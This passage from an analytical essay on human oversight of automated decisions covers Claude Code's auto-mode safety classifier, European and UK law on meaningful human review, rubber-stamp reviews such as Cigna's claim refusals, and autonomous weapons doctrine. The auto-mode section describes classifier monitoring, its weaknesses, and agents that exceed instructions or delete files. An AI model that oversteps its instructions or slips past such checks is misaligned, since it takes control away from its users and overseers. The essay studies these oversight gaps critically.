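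Having every user share one checker also has advantages. When Apollo found weaknesses, Anthropic could correct them for everyone at once, whereas no software update can make tired people more careful. A company can also test a new version of the classifier on the same thousand commands every week, which would be slow and expensive with human testers. This makes an automated check a much better candidate for an oversight guarantee than a person clicking "approve". But a measured rate applies only to the version that the company tested. Anthropic can change the model behind the classifier remotely and has added to its rules many times, so the 89 per cent figure needs regular re-testing if it is to describe the version people are using. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, which is a sensible way to handle a failed check.

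The premise about purpose is also incomplete, because approval identifies a person who decided that the action should go ahead. In auto mode, the user chose a setting or left it alone, and Anthropic chose how cautious the classifier should be, but nobody decided on the particular deletion. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". In that case, the user is responsible for having trusted the check with this kind of work. Little is lost if the user would have approved the action without reviewing it, as the loan manager did with unopened files. But for a few consequential actions, an organisation may reasonably want a named person who has thought about the decision.

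Companies can also keep the agent in a closed environment, from which it cannot reach anything valuable, instead of relying on a person or a classifier. Willison was more inclined to work on this after Anthropic's announcement. Like a speed limiter, a closed environment can support a strong guarantee against the failures it covers. Anthropic objects that each new task needs fresh configuration, and that an agent that must use the network or the host computer can't stay fully enclosed. An agent that only has to tidy a copy of some files can stay enclosed, so it hardly matters who approves each of its commands.

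### What the rule now asks of a person

Under auto mode, the user sets the task and may approve a plan. After that, Claude Code asks for a decision only in some cases, such as when the user has written a rule requiring one, when a tool needs a person's answer, or when the classifier has blocked too many actions. Anthropic's test provides little evidence about how well people handle these rare prompts. They might look more carefully because a prompt is unusual, or they might have been away for an hour and not know what the agent was doing, as Bainbridge feared would happen to an operator summoned by an alarm.

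Some very serious decisions have moved from the user to the classifier. According to the September documentation, if an agent tries to delete the user's entire home directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval in manual mode and even in the mode that turns off nearly all other prompts. In auto mode, the classifier decides unless the user has written a rule that requires a prompt.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its customers seem to agree. Kunsman switches to checking each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Switching modes works only if the user can tell beforehand that a session will be dangerous, but an agent that exceeds its instructions can make a harmless-looking task dangerous halfway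 through. A rule tied to an action, like Magnussen's, applies in any session where the agent attempts that action.

Much of the person's job has therefore become what Baum and Laux call anticipatory: setting limits before the agent runs. Users can tell the agent "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the instruction can be lost. Anthropic advises a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee, but many instructions can't be written as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that programmers had written for Claude Code in plain language. An automated count found that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of them, and checks by human readers suggested that even this figure was too high. A fixed rule can't enforce "never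 commit secrets", for example, because it can match only the form of a command, and the instruction depends on what a file contains.

A person still has to judge the quality of the finished work, because the classifier checks for dangerous actions and lets most edits inside the project through without reviewing them. The amount of work to judge is growing. According to Inc. Russia's report on Anthropic's study of its own staff, by August 2026 their agents worked six hours for every human hour, and even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. The programmers in the earlier coding experiment had far less to read and still left most of the silent defects in place.

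## Human review of automated decisions about people

When a lender's software refuses someone a loan in Europe, the applicant's legal rights can depend on whether a person approved the refusal. Human approval rarely affects a user's legal rights when a coding agent deletes a file in auto mode. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from an organisation that works with London's borough councils, identifies two roles for human review in data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it can also be required in its own right.

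### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or a job would usually have such an effect. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

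Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants, each of whom has the right to ask for a person to review the decision. The lender then hires a clerk to confirm each refusal. If the clerk's confirmation counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies and the applicants lose that right, even if the clerk never changes an outcome. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that such laws may encourage organisations to add a superficial reviewer to avoid the rules.

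European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in 2020 that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

According to Baum and Laux, lawyers widely read Article 22 as calling for a person in the loop, meaning someone without whom the decision could not be made. The clerk passes that test because no refusal goes out unless the clerk clicks. The regulators' guidance adds a condition about how the clerk reaches the decision, which an inspector will find much harder to check than whether the clerk clicked.

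The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone credit, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny making any decision and the lender could attribute the decision to its staff.

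Under the SCHUFA judgment, an automated credit score can fall under Article 22 even if a person makes the final decision. This depends on whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court set no numerical threshold for that. To apply the test, a court needs evidence of how lenders use the scores, such as how often they lend to people who score badly.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud and said that staff on a risk team had looked into the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications the staff had, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers. After this ruling, a company that relies on human review should expect to have to prove that the review was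 real.

In a later case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers over low customer ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what appears to be the same case without naming the company, and reports that 171 people had complained and that no human assessment took place. The quality of human review was therefore not in dispute. Uber has appealed.

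### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if an organisation reaches it with "no meaningful human involvement". The provision took full effect on 5 February 2026. "Meaningful" had previously appeared only in guidance, so the law's wording is now stricter.

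However, the consequences of falling within the definition are milder. Mills & Reeve explain that a UK organisation can now make automated decisions on the basis of its own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore has less incentive to add a token human reviewer to avoid the rules, and would also find it harder to avoid them that way.

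The Act does not define "meaningful", but the one factor it requires people to consider is how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can declare by regulation that a type of review does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to exclude token reviews or to accept them as meaningful.

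The test is weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Suppose software flags a traveller and gives an officer ten minutes to object, but the officer is away and nobody reviews the decision. It still does not count as entirely automated, because the process included an opportunity to object.

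The ordinary test applies to police forces, but they can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Since the person affected may never learn of the decision, that reconsideration may be the only chance to correct it.

The ICO opened a consultation on guidance for the new test on 31 March 2026. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a reviewer should have the authority, the information and a genuine capacity to change the outcome before the decision takes effect. These conditions cover much of what determines the share of errors that reviewers catch, though the article mentions no requirement to measure whether reviewers find errors.

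The ICO also reported on recruitment after speaking to about 30 employers. Many described their software as supporting human decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* notes that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably breaking the rules, and they agreed to act on its recommendations.

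An employer can make this mistake in good faith when shortlisting. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software picks 20, and a manager reads those 20 applications carefully. The manager may correct many mistakes among the 20, but cannot correct any wrongful rejection among the other 380, whose applications only the software assessed. The manager could also read a random 40 of the rejected applications to estimate how many good candidates the employer is losing, but the remaining 340 applicants would still not get a human decision. Tech Times adds that the ICO sees a separate fairness risk when an employer reviews some candidates and not others at the same stage, so an employer would need to use such a sample to test the software, not to give the sampled applicants a second chance.

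The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance should follow in the summer. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming in November, and Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

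### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 22 no longer applies if an organisation properly involves a person in the decision. By contrast, the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act generally apply to "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help determine who receives public benefits. Tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, unless they profile people.

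Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person whose contribution is necessary to the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring an overseer who can correct the system. An organisation might need both. A benefits officer who must sign every decision but cannot tell when the software is wrong does not satisfy Article 14.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The first paragraph requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The second requires this oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build these measures into the system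 or identify measures to be carried out by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For each item, the table gives an invented recruitment example in which the provider might comply and the review could still fail.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How the review could still fail |
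|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the software misjudges career breaks, but has 300 CVs to clear by noon |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter has taken a course on it and still follows the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the score, but the recruiter remembers it as a chance of success |
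| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The employer demands a written defence of every override, so recruiters avoid them |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | The recruiter stops it after it has rejected thousands of people |

The law is unusual in naming a specific psychological weakness, automation bias. But the duty is to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of this tendency, and awareness does not necessarily remove it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

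Some of these failures are the deployer's responsibility. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who must review 300 CVs by noon arguably lacks that support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months where they control them. The article lets deployers organise their own staff and sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per reviewer.

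The last paragraph of Article 14 requires two people to separately check the results of remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face on a street camera and a police list. The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

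The Act's preamble makes the check less demanding than it sounds. One of the two people may be the system's own operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Logs can prove that two people pressed a button at different times, but not that the second person formed an opinion before learning the first person's.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed all these high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready.

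In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complained in November that nobody had told companies exactly how to comply with the requirement or how it would be enforced. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since national authorities will be able to fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The complaint about compliance is fairer, because National Law Review's advice that oversight must be "substantive rather than merely procedural" doesn't give companies a figure for how many errors their reviewers should catch.

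### A test with 1,411 professionals

Article 14 assumes that informed people can reduce the risks of a flawed system. The European Commission's own research centre tested something close to this assumption with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

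The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" programs did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" programs used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their payment depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that their program took account of gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

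The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair programs than the discriminatory generic ones. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair programs and turned into discrimination against women with the generic ones. Professionals using the generic programs also discriminated against Italians, and the fair programs did not remove the nationality bias.

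Even when a program's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the program, but they followed it too little to benefit from its accuracy and on average earned no more with advice than without it. They still followed it enough for its discrimination to influence their choices.

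The payment may explain part of the result. On the researchers' data, the generic hiring program was right 91 per cent of the time and the fair one 85 per cent, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. A participant who wanted the money had a reason to follow a program that discriminated. Real recruiters can face a similar conflict. In interviews afterwards with only 13 of the participants, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two clashed, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

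The experiment was also much simpler than real recruitment. Participants knew six facts about each applicant and could not ask questions or call a referee. A recruiter with a full application might notice that the software had undervalued someone. Even so, the study casts serious doubt on whether a warning is enough, because the participants were professionals who had been warned.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

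Human review can become a formality. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims in which the treatment was not on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed off the refusals in batches.

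At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours. If they had spent five minutes on each, the refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for the two months. That saving gives an insurer a strong reason to have doctors sign refusals without reading the cases.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could mean that the doctors read nothing, or that they spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the rest. In either case, almost no claims received a doctor's judgement.

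Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that most of the claims it handled were paid automatically. The company also said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. That last point matters, but patients may still have to pay for the treatment. Whether the tool counts as AI matters less, because a simple list can also be wrong about an unusual patient.

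Cigna could have made the stronger argument that if the list is nearly always right, a doctor who reads every file will change few decisions, and the money might do more good elsewhere. ProPublica's figures do not show how many refusals were mistaken. To find out, independent doctors could read a random 400 of the refused claims, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. If they found very few errors, a state might reasonably let the program refuse claims by itself and offer patients a proper appeal. Until then, patients who hear that a doctor reviewed their claim will think it received more attention than it did.

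### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on the human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He found that all three approaches share two flaws.

Human oversight policies are flawed partly because people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often detained people whom a program recommended releasing, and have treated Black defendants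 more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how a program works can increase people's trust in its wrong answers.

The evidence about judges is more open to dispute than the evidence about the police. A match is either correct or not, but a judge may have lawful reasons to detain someone that a risk score leaves out. Green accepts that scores omit things judges must consider, but argues that people cannot reliably combine a score with other factors, because the score draws their attention to risk. The racial difference is harder to defend, since the defendants had the same score.

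Some regulators' guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Green objects that more disagreement does not mean better decisions. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 wrong. A perfect reviewer reverses those 40. A reviewer who reverses 40 at random will fix one or two mistakes and overturn about 38 correct decisions, leaving around 77 wrong. Both reviewers override 4 per cent of decisions, even though the second nearly doubles the number of errors.

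The other flaw is that the policies legitimise systems that governments should not be using. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court acknowledged concerns about the program's errors and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge, and if it may, the concerns about its quality still apply. Relying on the judge allowed the court to avoid deciding whether the program was good enough to use in sentencing. This reliance on human review also exposes the reviewer to blame for faults that others built into the system.

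Some people read the evidence less bleakly. Even Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives similar examples. It argues that oversight sometimes works but often fails, and concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight.

### Making institutions justify the system first

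Green would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. A government agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose.

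If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that proposes human oversight would also need evidence that it works. Green suggests testing the arrangement in a laboratory, first with ordinary people, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the results after adoption, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. A democratically accountable body or the public would have to approve the report before the agency could begin. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using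 surveillance technology.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects of many types of high-risk system on fundamental rights before first using them, and to notify a regulator of the results. The assessment must describe how the organisation will carry out human oversight, but it need not include evidence that the oversight catches errors, and nobody has to approve the assessment.

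One objection to Green's proposal is that delay can also harm people. He cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants. Suppose an agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 12 per cent of claims and a program would wrongly refuse 8 per cent. If the agency handles 50,000 claims during a year of testing and hearings, it will wrongly refuse 2,000 more than it would have with the program. The proposal requires evidence for the new arrangement but not for the old one. Green rightly answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change its existing process, but his rules would not make the agency improve it. An agency could reduce the problem by testing its caseworkers and the program on the same past claims, so that the public could compare the two.

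A test before adoption may also overstate how well reviewers will catch mistakes later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time, and were worse at noticing even obvious errors when the systems later went wrong. An official who catches 70 per cent of planted mistakes in the first week may catch far fewer after a year. Green's plan for continued monitoring would help, provided the agency keeps planting mistakes and doesn't just count overrides.

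Public approval can also become a formality. A council could approve a 200-page report that no member has read, much as Cigna's doctors approved the refusals. The proposal has the advantage that the agency must publish its evidence, so an outside researcher can find the weak points. But this works only if somebody has the time and skill to check the evidence, which is more likely for police facial recognition in a large city than for a benefits program in a small one.

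Approving a system also does little for the person it wrongs. Someone who loses a benefit because of a mistaken record needs an official who will listen and can change the decision that week. Green points out that a right to request human review burdens people who may not know about the right or be able to use it, though he does not want to abolish human review. An agency could also test its appeals process by submitting appeals against decisions it knows to be wrong and recording how many its staff correct and how long they take.

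## Human judgement exercised before an autonomous weapon acts

A missile strike can't be reversed the way a wrongly stopped benefit payment can, yet US policy allows a weapon to choose and attack a target without a person approving the attack. The policy still requires human judgement, but people can exercise it earlier, when they design and test the weapon, write the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and decide to deploy it. Suppose an officer releases a drone at noon to search a valley for rocket launchers, and at three o'clock it finds one and destroys it. The officer decided to use force three hours before the strike, without knowing exactly where it would happen.

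### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship the pilot chose, attacks only the targets or groups of targets that a person has selected.

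The directive sets no minimum level of judgement. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. On this reading, judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

| Stage | What the directive requires | What people do not yet know |
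|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Where forces will use the weapon |
| Senior review | Approval before development and again before fielding | Which commander will use it, and against whom |
| Training | Operators who understand its limits, and controls they can read | What they will face |
| Order to deploy | Care, and compliance with the law of war and rules of engagement | What will be nearby when it fires |
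| The attack | No approval by a person | |

The tests must show that the weapon completes its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. This requirement resembles the part of an oversight guarantee that covers what happens when the conditions lapse, but it works only if the weapon can detect the lapse. A drone can check a clock and its own position, but if its recognition software mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, nothing will prompt it to request input.

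Some weapons do not have to go through the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need, and the directive exempts most semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack. Commanders and operators must still use all of these weapons with appropriate care, a duty that the 2023 revision kept, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

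The directive's first version, from November 2012, contains the same phrase about appropriate levels of judgement. The defence news site Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version was longer, at 24 pages rather than 15, and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide weapons through review, but no major new limits. The site also quoted a description of the revision as "not a major policy change" and noted that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

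In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

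The dispute over definitions affects which weapons need senior review. CSIS wants the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, to count as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose software finds a vehicle, ranks it as the most urgent target and picks a gun to fire at it, and a soldier presses "accept". Because the gun attacks only a target that a person selected, it could count as semi-autonomous and not need senior review, even though the software did most of the selecting.

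The Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that a person initiates actions today, but future forces may use "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, the person would change from a gate to a switch. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the passage comes from a chapter about the future and the official did not define "critical".

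### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One test is to change a fact and see whether the behaviour changes, for example whether a weapon aimed at a tank would hold its fire if an ambulance were there instead.

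Under the other condition, tracing, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and its possible effects, and must recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack at the last moment. A weapon could satisfy both after a decision made in advance, and could fail both even with an operator at the controls. Tracking differs from the directive's central phrase mainly because it concerns how the weapon behaves rather than the opportunity people have to exercise judgement.

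The commander of a battery that defends an airfield against ballistic missiles wants it to stop missiles and spare friendly and civilian aircraft. Tracking is feasible, because a ballistic missile normally follows a very different path from an airliner. Tracing requires the commander to understand the system well enough. A commander who believes that the software never confuses an aircraft with a missile lacks that understanding, even if they are on the spot, know the local air traffic and can switch the battery off.

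A loitering weapon circles over an area for hours looking for enemy radar vehicles and dives on one when it detects its radar signal. The officer who launches it wants to destroy radars, but also to spare civilians and to stop if the two sides agree a truce. A weapon that detects only radar signals can't respond to a bus parked beside the target. The officer can reduce this risk by sending it over empty desert, where a bus is unlikely. Over a town, the weapon fails the tracking condition however carefully the officer chose the time of launch. The officer could still meet the tracing condition by understanding what the weapon will not detect, and would then be answerable for having sent it over a town.

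### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide, followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified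 the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

Several of the causes were decisions other people had made earlier. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew did not have a full picture of nearby air traffic.

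In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles but blamed the shootings of aircraft on poor identification equipment, too little shared information about air traffic, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That way of operating suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force noted that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

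In the Tornado case, a person decided to fire, which satisfied the kind of rule that many critics of autonomous weapons want. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to intervene and lacked the information to recognise the mistake.

In the Hornet case, by contrast, an officer made a decision without understanding that it would lead to a launch. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a false track resembling a ballistic missile appeared, and the officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was set to engage automatically, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

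Tracking failed in both cases because everyone involved wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but the system did not respond to the fact that these were friendly. Whether tracing failed is more debatable. The designers knew the software but not the airspace, and the crews knew how to operate the system but had learned to trust it. A senior commander who knew that a battery was going into service without its communications might have understood enough to be answerable. The task force's remedy was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

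### Whether judgement in advance is enough

The case for relying on earlier judgement starts from ordinary weapons. A gun crew fires at a position miles away and can't recall the shell, yet nobody expects them to approve the impact separately, because they approved it when they decided to fire. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows what an autonomous weapon will attack, where and for how long has already judged every attack it makes.

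This requires the commander to foresee what the weapon will do. The Red Cross disputes that commanders can, arguing that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable" in a way that a bullet is not, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Testing helps, but it can cover only some situations, and an enemy has good reason to create others. The 2012 directive listed jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

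The argument also holds only if the facts behind the decision remain true until the weapon fires. Suppose a commander confirms that an area contains no civilian vehicle that the weapon could mistake for a target, but such a vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any ten minutes.

| Time since the commander checked | Chance that at least one has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes | 6% |
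| 2 hours | 22% |
| 4 hours | 38% |

The chance of a wrongful attack is lower than these figures, because the weapon may never see the vehicle or may identify it correctly. But even an excellent judgement by the commander is much less reliable after four hours than after one minute. A half-hour limit on the mission would largely solve the problem in this example. Sending the weapon over open sea, where few vehicles or vessels appear, would also help. So would a video link, although militaries want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam such links.

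With a missile battery, little changes between the order to fire and the interception, but people may have made the relevant judgement years earlier. The Patriot was operated on the assumption that there would be many missiles and few friendly aircraft. That assumption was already false when the war began, so a time limit on each mission would not have helped. Somebody needed to check the assumptions behind the settings against the actual airspace before switching the battery on.

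Supporters of judgement in advance can also argue that a later human decision would add little. The Tornado shooting partly supports them, because a person made that decision and got it wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, though the survey is not direct evidence about weapons. But an operator who watches a loitering weapon for hours has far more time than a crew with one minute, and if the video is clear, the operator can look at the target and call off the attack.

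Judgement in advance is therefore easiest to defend for fast defensive systems whose settings fit local conditions. These systems act so quickly that the situation has little time to change and a person has little time to improve on the decision. It is hardest to defend for a long search over a populated area, where the situation can change a great deal and a person would often have had time to notice.

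### Objections to the control standard

In a 2024 book chapter, the philosopher Linda Eggert raised three problems with meaningful human control. Wilson and colleagues list them as compliance, dignity and responsibility. The weapons described above show why each is a problem.

Human control does not ensure lawful attacks, because soldiers in full control of their weapons sometimes break the law of war, by accident or on purpose. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same conditions, a rule requiring close human control would lead to more civilian deaths. But someone would have to show that the weapon does better, and tests on a range can't reproduce everything that happens in a war.

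Many people feel that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, because that would violate the victim's dignity. Requiring a person to approve the attack may not satisfy them if the operator sees only a dot on a screen and has ten seconds to respond. It is hard to see how such a rushed approval treats the victim with more respect than a careful decision a person made the day before.

Responsibility is a problem because a person with formal control can be blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. The people who attacked the Tornado followed their rules and acted on the computer's output. Tracing partly addresses this by placing responsibility with someone who understood the system rather than with whoever was operating it. Tracking likewise helps with compliance, as long as the reasons the weapon responds to include the law. Neither condition does much to address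 the concern about dignity.

### The UN talks

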